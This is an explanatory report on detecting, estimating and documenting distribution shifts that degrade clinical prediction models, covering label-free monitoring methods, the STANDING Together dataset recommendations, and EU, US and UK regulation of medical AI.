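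For each possible shift, the researchers divided the records into a reference set and a comparison set, such as patients from before and after a change in testing. They trained a model on the reference set and compared its outputs for the two sets with an MMD test, a method they chose because it worked best on artificial shifts. They repeated the test with increasingly large samples, and moved a 14-day window through the records to find when a shift occurred. Detection does not require outcomes from the comparison set, but the researchers had them, so they could also measure performance.

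| Change | Shift detected? | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals adopted high-sensitivity troponin tests | No | – |
| One hospital changed its number of BNP tests | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.26 for nervous system diseases |
| The same hospital changed its number of D-dimer tests | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.16 for digestive diseases and 0.11 for tumours |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Not overall, but in April 2020 | – |
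| A model from community hospitals moved to academic ones | Yes | AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 for younger ones |

BNP is a hormone that rises in heart failure, and D-dimer is a protein fragment that can indicate a blood clot. For respiratory diseases, the changes in testing for both coincided with a 0.12 drop in AUROC. These shifts began with a change in how many tests staff ordered, as in a clinical presence shift, rather than with a new laboratory method.

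The test detected no shift after the documented troponin upgrade, but the troponin results may still have changed. The test compared the model's outputs, and troponin may have had too little influence on them for a change to show.

The choice of period can affect whether a shift is detected. Comparing all the pandemic records with earlier ones revealed no shift, but using the 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

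With the move from community to academic hospitals, the AUROC for younger patients rose, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity over all thresholds, fell by 0.26. Whether the shift was harmful for these patients therefore depends on the measure. The researchers detected no shift in the move from academic to community hospitals.

The losses within diagnosis groups are less certain than they look, because the paper's margins of error come from training the model five times with different random starting values and don't reflect chance differences between small groups of patients. The researchers also examined many groups, so the largest losses are likely to be partly due to chance.

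### Updating the model after an alarm

An alarm can also trigger an update to the model. Subasri and colleagues simulated this for March 2019 to August 2020. Each day, their program tested the last 14 days of data for a shift. After an alarm, it trained the model further on data from recent patients. The best version used 1,000 hospital stays for each test, a significance level of 1%, and the previous 60 days of data for each update.

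Updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Training for too long at each update made the model fit recent patients too closely and lose what it had learned from earlier ones. Using all recent patients worked better than using only those for whom the model's predictions had been correct.

The paper reports that during the pandemic the updated model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. This is implausibly large, because an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. Yet the same study found no overall shift during the pandemic, and it reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model in various diagnosis groups. Updating may well have helped, but the size of the gain needs checking. The researchers also appear to have chosen the settings using the same months in which they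 measured the gain, which would inflate the result.

This strategy needs recent labels even though the alarm doesn't, so it suits a model that predicts death within two weeks better than one that predicts outcomes years ahead. If the model has already influenced treatment, an update can also introduce the feedback problems described earlier.

### Estimating performance without labels

A more direct approach is to estimate performance from the model's own outputs. A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. If it predicts a 20% risk of disease and therefore outputs "no disease", its confidence is 80%. For a perfectly calibrated model, average confidence equals accuracy.

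Neural networks are often overconfident, however, so their average confidence usually overestimates their accuracy. Two common methods correct this estimate using labelled reference data. Suppose a model is right for 90% of reference images. Across all the reference images, its average confidence is 95%, and its confidence is above 70% for 90% of them. On new images, its average confidence falls to 89%, and its confidence is above 70% for only 80% of them.

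| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | New average | 89% |
| Difference of confidences | 90% − (95% − 89%) | 84% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of new images above 0.7 | 80% |

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which sets the threshold so that the share of reference images above it equals the known accuracy. On general image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, although no method can work for every kind of shift. In the invented example, the estimates differ by up to nine points, and it is impossible to tell which is closest without labels.

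Accuracy is often a poor measure in medicine. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that never detects it is 99% accurate. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the whole confusion matrix, the table of correct and incorrect predictions for patients with and without the disease. It applies the methods above separately to flagged and unflagged patients.

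Suppose a model flags 240 of 1,000 patients, and the estimated positive and negative predictive values are 50% and 95%. Then 120 flagged patients have the disease, as do 38 of the 760 unflagged ones. The estimated sensitivity is 120 out of 158, or 76%.

Flühmann and colleagues tested this on three large public collections of chest X-rays. They trained models on each collection to detect three conditions, then tested them on the other two. For new images from the same collection, the estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points. For images from the other collections, the average error was about 5 points, too large to distinguish an accuracy of 90% from one of 85%. Their version of average thresholded confidence gave the best estimates overall. Raw confidence gave very poor estimates of positive predictive value.

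Simulated shifts revealed two weaknesses. In the first simulation, the researchers added white bars to the sides of some images so that the bars usually accompanied the disease, and the model learned to rely on them. When the new images mostly broke this pattern, the model's performance fell. Its estimated performance fell by less, so a hospital would have received a warning that understated the problem.

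The second weakness was prior shift, which caused problems for every method. In the earlier example of flagged patients, the positive predictive value rose from 47% to 67% when prevalence doubled. If every flagged patient gets the same score, the model's confidence stays the same, so the estimated value remains at 47%. That would mean about 113 of the 240 flagged patients have the disease, when 160 do. Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining performance estimates with methods that detect and identify shifts, because the type of shift determines how far an estimate can be trusted.

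Better calibration may make performance estimates more accurate under some shifts. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) points out that models are often overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones, so one correction for all classes can leave both wrong. The paper's tool, MOVAL, calibrates each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. In tests on medical and ordinary images, mainly with acquisition shifts, its estimation error on real-world classification tasks was 43% lower than that of earlier methods. Flühmann and colleagues, by contrast, found no conclusive benefit from calibrating their chest X-ray models, whether for all classes together or class by class.

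Calibration can't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar images. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz, 2023) explains that a model's probabilities can reflect uncertainty between two similar-looking diagnoses, but are a poor indicator that an image is unlike any the model has seen before. The model may assign high confidence to an image from a new scanner because it was never trained to lower its confidence on such images.

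Similar methods exist for tables of patient data. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues developed one in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (2025) because they consider drift detection an inadequate measure of how a shift affects performance. Their method assumes a covariate shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most research on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, and instead addresses cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty.

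Choosing between models may be easier than estimating how well each one performs. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at new hospitals without labels from those hospitals. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, meaning that only two adjacent models were swapped. A correct ranking could help a hospital choose a model, but even the best of the six might not be good enough to use.

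### Learning to predict errors

Another method, from *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), uses labelled reference data to train a second model to predict the first model's errors. The second model doesn't need to predict the exact size of each error, as long as it can usually tell large errors from small ones. The method sets a threshold for the predicted error so that at most 20% of the reference records above it actually have small errors. In use, the monitor tracks the share of new records above the threshold and raises an alarm if this share has risen by more than chance would explain.

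The researchers simulated shifts in four datasets, one of them from a US health survey. Their monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they tracked the average predicted error instead, they detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. The monitor worked even though the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors.

Real shifts were harder to detect. In US census data, where the task was to predict income in different states and years, the monitor found 48% of the harmful shifts, though only 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

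The method limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm, but only if small errors that look large do not become more common. Checking this requires labels. The limit does not apply to missed shifts. The second model receives only the inputs, so the monitor would miss the new treatment in the marker example.

Badea and colleagues compared a version of this method with others and found that it predicted changes in the Brier score no better than guessing. That was not a fair test, because their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors and they did not use the full method for monitoring over time.

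### Should a monitor report every change or only harmful ones?

The main argument for reporting only harmful shifts is the work of investigating the others. Suppose that 50 shifts occur in a hospital's data over several years and five of them reduce performance. A monitor that detected 97% of all shifts, like the one for X-ray representations, would raise about 49 alarms to find those five. One that performed as Amoukou and colleagues' monitor did on the census data would find two or three of them, with hardly any false alarms. The cause of a shift is often difficult to find, and Kore and colleagues write that no trustworthy automated method can yet explain it. Staff who have investigated dozens of harmless shifts may stop taking the alarms seriously.

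But the second monitor would miss about half of the harmful shifts, and without labels the hospital would not know which ones. Every label-free estimate of harm depends on an assumption about the shift. A test for any change makes weaker assumptions, so it can also indicate that an estimate of performance may no longer be reliable. For example, a sudden change in the images is a reason to distrust a stable confidence score.

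Kore and colleagues add that a hospital may need to know about a shift even if it has labels. Suppose 8% of a model's alerts for men are false, and 20% of its alerts for women. A hospital whose patients are 90% men checks the alerts of 90 men and 10 women every month, and finds that 9.2% are false. If its patients become 90% women, the true figure rises to 18.8%, but a monthly sample of 90 men and 10 women still gives 9.2%. If an alarm alerted the hospital to the change in patients, it would know to choose a new sample. Labels generated by software also need checking after a shift, because the software may have become less accurate too.

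Badea and colleagues' changes had no effect on the outputs of the classifiers they tested, but they could matter later if a hospital replaced a classifier's last layer or used the same representations for another purpose. The new outputs could depend on directions in the representations that did not affect the old ones.

Badea and colleagues propose monitoring a model at three levels: its representations, its outputs and, when they arrive, the labels. If only the representations change, staff should check the equipment, the image processing and the mix of patients. They would withdraw or recalibrate the model only if they had further evidence, such as a change in its outputs or a fall in measured performance, or if a rule the hospital had set in advance called for it. This seems better than treating every alarm as a failure, but the researchers tested the monitors only on altered images and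 did not try the full system in a hospital.

A hospital's need for alarms that detect any change in the data depends mainly on how soon it receives labels. If reliable outcomes arrive within days for nearly every patient, the hospital can track performance directly, including within patient groups, and use tests for a shift mostly to find the cause of a decline. If outcomes take months or experts have to supply them, the hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay for new labels. It would need labels for about 85 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%.

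## What should be documented about shifts, and what do regulators require?

At La Fe, analysts had to ask the hospital's experts to explain the breaks they had found. If the people who compile a dataset record such changes as they happen, later users can look them up. The STANDING Together recommendations on health data are meant to make this normal practice.

### Recommendation 1.1f

For datasets that cover a period of time or exist in several versions, Alderman and colleagues recommend that curators describe known or expected changes over time in the population, in medical practice and in data collection, including the devices, sensors and software used (recommendation 1.1f). Curators are the people who decide what a dataset contains, process the data and make them available.

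According to the accompanying explanation, curators can learn of a shift by analysing the recorded data or from their knowledge of the clinical context. The recommendation leaves out undetectable shifts, presumably because nobody can describe a change without evidence of it. But hospital staff may know about a change that can't be detected in the data. In the earlier example of a treatment that prevents unrecorded deaths after discharge, a curator who knows about the treatment can list it as an expected shift. Under Recommendations 1.3a and 1.3c, on limitations and missing data, the curator can also state that these deaths are missing, to warn users where a shift could go unnoticed.

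It is unclear whether "expected" also covers future changes, such as a planned replacement of laboratory equipment, although these would matter for a dataset that the hospital keeps updating.

Recommendation 1.1f doesn't require a date, a size or any evidence for each change. A curator could arguably comply by writing only that clinical practice evolved during the study period. Differences between hospitals come under 1.1e, which is about combining data from several sources, and 1.3d, which is about differences between groups in how staff and devices acquired the data. A dataset collected over a few weeks falls outside 1.1f, but 1.1a calls for the collection period, so users can still tell how old the data are.

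### How STANDING Together reached a consensus

The STANDING Together programme began in December 2021. Its researchers reviewed existing standards, surveyed experts and drafted 30 items. They then used a modified Delphi process, in which participants vote and comment on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise the text between rounds. The first online round had 194 participants from 25 countries, and the second had 106. A third round, on a single item that arose from a public consultation, had 71. In June 2023, 26 people met for two days to discuss every item, removing three and adding one. This left 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them.

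The online votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because an item stayed on the list unless at least 75% of respondents voted to exclude it, and none did. The meeting had a stricter rule, under which an item needed 70% of the votes to stay, but only 26 people took part. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired respondents may have accepted most items without much thought. Even full agreement would only show what people think curators should do, not that models built on well-documented data perform better.

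STANDING Together first published the recommendations in October 2023, in *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies*. Recommendation 1.1f had the same wording as in December 2024 except for one comma, but the 2023 document had no explanations, so it didn't mention that some shifts might be undetectable. The research team wrote the explanations and sent them to the meeting's participants and a working group for review. The Delphi participants therefore voted on Recommendation 1.1f, but not on the division into known, expected and undetectable shifts.

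### What curators know that users can't see

Alderman and colleagues point out that users can detect some of a dataset's limitations, but only its curators can know about others. Curators know the real dates in a dataset like MIMIC-III, the rules for including patients, and any codes they merged. They may also know what happened at the hospital before the first record.

Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Barriers to Working With National Health Service England's Open Data*, describe what happens when users don't have this information. Their team runs OpenPrescribing.net, which shows what English general practices prescribe. A revision of the drug codes moved linaclotide from a group of drugs for gut spasms to one for constipation and gave it a new code. A search with the current code therefore finds no prescriptions before 2014, and on a heatmap linaclotide would look like a new drug.

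The team didn't realise that codes could change until users asked about drugs that had apparently disappeared. The NHS Business Services Authority, which publishes the data, had a spreadsheet of each January's changes, but it wasn't online and the team had to request it by email.

A familiar variable can have an unexpected meaning. For some products, a pack of 56 items was sometimes recorded as a quantity of 56 and sometimes as 1. If a practice's records switched between these conventions, its prescribing would appear to rise or fall 56-fold. New practices also had to report how many patients they had, but could enter a nominal figure below 100. Bacon and Goldacre found no documentation, so they had to guess that they should ignore any figure that low.

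### A model entry

Suppose a hospital publishes a dataset of its adult admissions from January 2019 to December 2024, about 1,000 a month. It includes deaths in hospital and the blood marker from the earlier examples. The table shows how the dataset's curators might document two changes.

| | New assay | New treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 March 2023 | 30 December 2024 |
| What changed | The laboratory replaced its marker test with a more sensitive one | Doctors began giving a new treatment to patients with a positive marker |
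| Variables affected | Marker result, and the risk of death for a given result | Drugs given, and deaths in hospital |
| Type of evidence | Known: of 200 stored samples tested with both assays, 60 were positive on the old one and 80 on the new one | Expected: the hospital's treatment protocol and a trial elsewhere |
| Size | Positive results rose from 30% to 40% of patients (Jensen–Shannon distance 0.09); deaths among positive patients fell from 40% to 31% | Not yet measurable; the trial found that the treatment halved mortality among positive patients |
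| Checked and not found | No change in age, sex or overall mortality (15.5%) between the 12 months before and the 12 months after | No change in marker results |
| Impossible to check | Deaths after discharge, which the hospital doesn't record | Mortality, because most treated patients were still in hospital when the data ended |

The stored samples are the most important evidence about why positive results rose from 30% to 40%. When the same samples were run on both assays, 30% were positive on the old one and 40% on the new one, so the change of assay alone is enough to explain the rise. Without that comparison, the rise could also have meant that the hospital had begun to admit sicker patients.

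Recommendation 1.1f doesn't require the last two rows. Without them, a user couldn't tell a dataset with only two shifts from one in which nobody had looked for others. It also helps to report how large a change the curators could have missed. With 12,000 admissions in each year, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 1.3 percentage points in overall mortality, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

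The curators could also add a column that records which assay produced each result. Recommendation 1.3d encourages this kind of detail about devices. The column would be more useful than a date if the laboratory had used both assays for a few weeks.

Curators should update the entry for the new treatment once its outcomes are available. If mortality falls, they can mark the shift as known and add its size. If it doesn't, they should record that and keep the old entry, since someone may already have built a model from it.

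### Datasheets, Healthsheet and change logs

Alderman and colleagues don't prescribe a format. They suggest two existing ones, from which they also took many of their recommendations on documentation.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes that every dataset come with written answers to a standard set of questions about its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The change of assay would fit under collection, and a correction in a later version under maintenance. The paper recommends that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group at the relevant stage. This suits the recording of shifts, because staff are more likely to remember why a laboratory changed its assay if someone asks them that month. But the paper's worked examples are a dataset of face photographs and one of film reviews, so they offer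 little guidance on changes in a hospital.

*Healthsheet* (2022) adapts the datasheet for health data. Its developers reviewed the literature, drafted a questionnaire and revised it after interviewing experts in machine learning, health and social research. They tried it on MIMIC-III and two multiple sclerosis datasets, MSOAC and Floodlight, and noted gaps in the existing documentation.

Bacon and Goldacre propose a simpler measure for NHS open data, which is that every dataset's catalogue entry should include a log of each format change and the reason for it. Users could subscribe to the log, receive advance notice of changes and report any that the NHS had failed to document. Bacon and Goldacre expect that having to give a reason would make staff consider whether a change was necessary. In one past change, a column that defined the unit for each drug's quantity disappeared without warning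 from the data for December 2018 onwards.

Their proposed log records changes in the files, so it would include the missing column but not a new treatment. A datasheet covers more, but it can go out of date if nobody revises it. A hospital could use both, describing the dataset in a datasheet or Healthsheet and adding entries like those above to a dated log.

No published audit appears to measure how often health datasets report changes over time. The closest evidence is *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), an audit of general machine-learning datasets. Documentation was most complete on how people could use the data and why the creators had made the dataset. It was least complete on how the data were collected and processed, where a new device or code would be recorded, and often had no information on these topics at all. How completely maintenance was documented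 differed greatly between repositories.

Health datasets may be better or worse than this. Alderman and colleagues cite several studies which found that these datasets often fail to report even who is in them. Good reporting of shifts therefore seems unlikely, but that finding doesn't measure it directly.

### Objections to documenting shifts

Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams may struggle to find time for documentation, and they want funders to pay for it. Goodwill alone may not be enough, because curators do the work while other people get most of the benefit.

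When changes are undocumented, each user also has to work them out separately. Bacon and Goldacre's team spent so long finding out what "quantity" meant that a tool for identifying cheaper prescriptions was several months late. They cite research showing that the tool saves the NHS millions of pounds a year. For the drug codes, a list of changes already existed, and publishing it would have taken almost no extra work.

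Documenting the real date of a change at a hospital can compromise patients' privacy, even if curators have shifted all of each patient's dates by the same amount, as in MIMIC-III. Suppose a patient's record shows a test on the old assay on 3 June 2150 and another on the new assay the next day. If the documentation gives the real date of the switch as 1 March 2023, anyone can work out the shift to within a day or so and use it to recover the patient's other dates.

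Curators can give only the year of the change, or leave out the date and mark each result with its assay. Users can still separate old results from new ones, but leaving out the date doesn't protect patients if the date of the switch is public. Recommendation 1.4c asks curators to include any formal assessment of disclosure risk in the documentation. Alderman and colleagues also warn that sensitive details may endanger people from persecuted groups. For example, an entry that attributes a shift to the arrival of a small refugee community might identify the refugees.

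Curators often don't know why their data changed. A university team may receive a hospital's records without ever meeting its laboratory staff. Sometimes the information exists but isn't usable. When Bacon and Goldacre asked for data on practice closures, the NHS Business Services Authority replied that it held this information only on paper forms.

Curators can document a shift without knowing its cause. For the Boston Children's data, they could record the October 1998 break, list the affected codes and state that the cause is unknown. Alderman and colleagues recommend saying so when information is unavailable and disclosing a limitation when in doubt about it. Before publication, curators can also make a heatmap for each variable and ask hospital staff about any breaks.

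A hospital could meet a documentation requirement with a paragraph too vague to be useful. Both *Datasheets for Datasets* and Alderman and colleagues say their questions are not meant as a checklist. Alderman and colleagues want curators to write a reflective statement on each recommendation instead of answering yes or no.

However, free text can be as uninformative as a ticked box, and it's harder to audit. A user can compare an entry with the data if it gives the date of a change, the variables affected and the size of the change. For example, if the curators of the hospital dataset report a rise in positive results in March 2023, a user can check that month. Specific fields therefore seem to protect against box-ticking better than an instruction to reflect, although a user still can't check for changes that the curators left out.

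### European Union

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the May 2026 agreement to amend the Act kept this rule. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

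The amendments postponed the main duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment apply earlier, from 2 December 2027.

Article 10 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to have suitable data governance practices. These must cover the data's origin and collection, preparation such as labelling and cleaning, and checks for biases, gaps and shortcomings. The data must also suit the setting where people will use the system. Under Annex IV, the manufacturer's technical documentation must describe the training data and where they came from. Neither text mentions distribution shift, but a manufacturer that knew of the new assay and left it out would struggle to argue that it had described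 how the data were collected.

Article 72 requires manufacturers to have a documented plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* identifies the postponed part of the Act as Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which includes Article 10 but not Article 72. But those sections also define which systems are high-risk, so for medical devices the monitoring duty should in practice start in 2028 too. Until then, manufacturers still have to monitor their products under EU device law, which applies to devices with or without AI.

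The details are unsettled. A manufacturer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The division between the two laws may also change, because a December 2025 Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

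### United States

The main US document on monitoring AI devices is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance marked as non-binding and not for implementation. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

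The draft recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a plan would describe how the manufacturer detects changes in performance and monitors possible causes, including shifts in input data. It would also cover updates and corrective action.

Whether a manufacturer needs such a plan depends on its route to market. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA doesn't usually require one for 510(k) clearance, the route most AI devices take, which is for devices similar to those already on sale. The agency may require one for a new type of device going through its De Novo process, or as a condition of premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices.

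A manufacturer may normally need a new FDA submission for a significant change to a device. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead include a plan for future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each. The plan's three parts describe the changes, set out the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their impact.

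Suppose a manufacturer sells the mortality model from the marker example and expects hospitals to adopt the more sensitive assay, which would make the unchanged model overpredict deaths. The manufacturer's plan could include recalibrating the model at each hospital that switches. It would state how many patients with known outcomes are needed for recalibration and how accurate the recalibrated model must be on a separate group of patients. The impact assessment would cover what happens if a hospital uses both assays at once.

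A change control plan covers changes to the device, so it doesn't have to list shifts in the training data. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* notes that this guidance and the draft on monitoring both recommend practices for managing data, including its collection, processing and annotation. Recording a change of assay would fit these practices, but the recommendation is much more general than 1.1f.

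Some companies oppose separate monitoring rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports their argument that existing quality systems already cover feedback, complaints and faulty products. The endoscope manufacturer Olympus agrees that data drift needs attention but wants to handle it through these systems, which would avoid duplicate paperwork. But a complaint system depends on someone noticing a problem, and a gradual loss of calibration may produce no complaints.

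The FDA is also looking for ways to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the agency has given a contract to ECRI, a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology, to help develop a framework for evaluating these devices over time where clinicians use them. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026 and said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He didn't name any hospitals or give a timetable or the contract's value. ECRI now also accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has begun to receive them.

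Schabacker wants manufacturers to disclose who was represented in their data, in something like a nutrition label. The label would help a hospital compare its patients with those in the data, but it would reveal the new assay only if it also listed changes over time.

### United Kingdom

Since June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices sold in Great Britain, including software and AI, have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their devices after sale. The rules, passed in 2024, concern a device's safety and performance in use, and don't specifically require manufacturers to document shifts in training data.

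In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) writes that the UK, the EU and the US moved more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey expects patients and developers to benefit from conditional authorisation and monitoring duties only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

Alderman and colleagues report that the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, includes STANDING Together as a tool for identifying bias in its programme for reforming the regulation of software and AI. This doesn't make the recommendations compulsory, and Alderman and colleagues leave regulators and funders to decide whether to require them. In 2021 the agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles under which datasets should represent the intended patients.

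### Documentation or monitoring?

Most of the rules concern monitoring. Only STANDING Together explicitly calls for a description of shifts in a dataset, and it is voluntary.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | Documenting shifts in a dataset | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Yes, known and expected shifts (1.1f) | Yes, a plan for monitoring risks (2.4a) |
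| EU AI Act | Applies to high-risk medical devices from August 2028 | Indirectly, through data origin, collection and shortcomings | Yes |
| EU device law | In force | Not specifically | Yes |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Draft, non-binding | Indirectly, through data management | Recommended, including input shifts |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final, non-binding | Indirectly, through data management | Mainly about planned changes to the device |
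| FDA contract with ECRI | In development | Not part of the announced work | Yes |
| British device regulations | In force | Not specifically | Yes |

The legal duties in the table fall mainly on manufacturers, who often don't compile the data they use. A manufacturer that pays a hospital for records can require a list of known and expected shifts in the contract, but one that uses a free public dataset has to rely on whatever the curators documented.

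## How can developers use a documented shift to anticipate its effect on an algorithm?

Developers can split the data at the date of a documented change, train a model on one side, and test how well it performs on the other. In the invented hospital dataset described earlier, the curators recorded that the laboratory adopted a more sensitive marker test on 1 March 2023. The records run from January 2019 to December 2024, which leaves 50 months before the change and 22 after it.

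### Testing across the documented date

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the records at the documented date, leaving out any weeks when the laboratory used both assays.
2. Set aside a test set from each period, keeping all of a patient's admissions together.
3. Train the same type of model on each period, using equal numbers of patients. Otherwise the older model might do better only because it had more data.
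4. Test each model on both test sets and arrange the results in a matrix.
5. Repeat the tests within groups of patients, such as older and younger people.

The table shows the matrix for the marker example. The percentage is the number of deaths the model predicts divided by the number that occur.

| | Tested on old-assay patients | Tested on new-assay patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on old-assay patients | 100%, AUROC 0.78 | 123%, AUROC 0.74 |
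| Trained on new-assay patients | 83%, AUROC 0.78 | 100%, AUROC 0.74 |

Both measures get worse along the first row, but retraining on the new assay fixes only the overprediction of deaths. In the second column, the AUROC is still only 0.74 after retraining, because the new assay separates high-risk from low-risk patients less well and retraining can't change that.

Performance also varies between periods for ordinary reasons. To measure this variation, developers can split the older records at a date with no documented change, such as March 2021, and build the same matrix. If performance drops as much across that date, the assay may not be responsible for the drop in 2023.

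The dashi library by Fernández-Narro and colleagues builds these matrices automatically, but only with two kinds of model based on decision trees. The same change might affect a neural network differently, even one trained on the same records, so its developers should also test the network itself.

### The change of diagnosis codes in Boston

Fernández-Narro and colleagues used MIMIC-IV to build a matrix for a hospital that had moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10. They used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019, of which 6,970 (2.9%) ended in death. ICD-9 has about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 about 68,000, so they first merged the codes into broad chapters common to both editions. With age, gender and ethnic group, this gave 61 inputs.

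The researchers trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on each year's data. They then tested every model on all 12 years, which gave 144 results for each type of model and measure of performance. Models generally did best when their training and test years were both before or both after the code change, so merging the codes had not removed the effect of the change. Some chapters, such as cardiovascular procedures, became less common after the change, probably because ICD-10 classifies some of the same care elsewhere. The death rate was stable, so there was no sign of a prior shift.

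The researchers then checked whether the data and the models' performance had changed at the same time. They made an IGT plot of the data and a similar map of the performance matrix, and used clustering software to divide the years on each into two groups. The data split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and the sensitivity of the random forests split into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019, so the two groupings differ only in where they place 2014.

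Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a match at least this close if the groupings were unrelated. There are 924 ways to choose six of the 12 years, and 14 of them would match the data's grouping, or its reverse, at least this well. The p-value is therefore 14/924, or about 0.015, which the paper reports as .02. The researchers ran 24 such tests, covering two types of model, six measures and two clustering methods. The p-value was .02 or .03 in 23 of them and .08 in the other, which tested the sensitivity of the gradient boosting models under one clustering method.

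### Is a shift in the data an early indicator?

Fernández-Narro and colleagues conclude that a shift in the data can be an early indicator of changes in performance. Their results show that the data and the models' performance both changed around the time of the new codes, but this is weak evidence that the first can predict the second.

Fisher's test assumes that every grouping of the 12 years is equally likely, but neighbouring years tend to be similar, so almost anything that changes over a decade will divide into an early group and a late one. If two unrelated series each split at a random point, the splits would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. One of the clustering methods also started from the first and last years, which made an early and a late group more likely on both maps.

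The test also does not measure the size of a change. The positive predictive value of the gradient boosting models was very similar in every year, yet its p-values were .02 and .03. Clustering software will divide the years into two groups even if the differences between the years are too small to matter.

The uncertain admission years in MIMIC-IV are another weakness. The researchers warn that their method of assigning years may have made the break look sharper than it was. They repeated the analysis with the dataset's original three-year periods and reached the same conclusions. However, there are only four such periods, so Fisher's test can't give a p-value below .25.

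All 24 tests concern one hospital and one dominant break, so they can't show how often a shift of that size reduces performance. In the pathology study described earlier, two shifts that were equally large as measured by MMD had opposite effects on AUROC.

The shift was "early" only in the sense that researchers could find it before training a model. They used all 12 years of data to draw the map and chose the models' risk threshold using data from the most recent year. In a prospective test, researchers would use only the records up to a certain date, predict which later changes would reduce performance and by how much, and then wait for the results.

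Other signals may give more warning. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical AI systems after deployment, found that missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available often preceded a loss of calibration. Changes in demographics and outcome frequency were less strongly and less consistently associated with it. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that developers should look closely at documented changes in workflow and software, even when the patients seem to be the same.

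### Forecasting by reweighting

The matrix requires data from both sides of a change. If developers expect only the mix of patients to change, they can make a forecast from old data alone. Overall sensitivity is an average of each group's sensitivity, weighted by the group's share of the cases (patients who have the outcome):

expected sensitivity = Σ (new share of cases in group g) × (old sensitivity in group g).

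Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 for patients under 65 and 0.75 for older patients, and each group accounts for half of the cases. Overall sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.825. If a new geriatric unit raises the older group's share of cases to 70%, the forecast overall sensitivity is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.795.

The weights must be each group's share of cases, which may differ from its share of all patients. If 70% of patients are older and they are twice as likely as younger patients to have the disease, they make up 82% of cases. The expected sensitivity is then about 0.78.

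The forecast also depends on how precisely the developers know each group's sensitivity. With 100 cases in each group, the 95% margin of error for the new sensitivity is about 0.06, twice the expected fall. The estimate of the fall is more precise, at 0.03 with a margin of 0.02, because errors in the group figures affect both the old and the new average.

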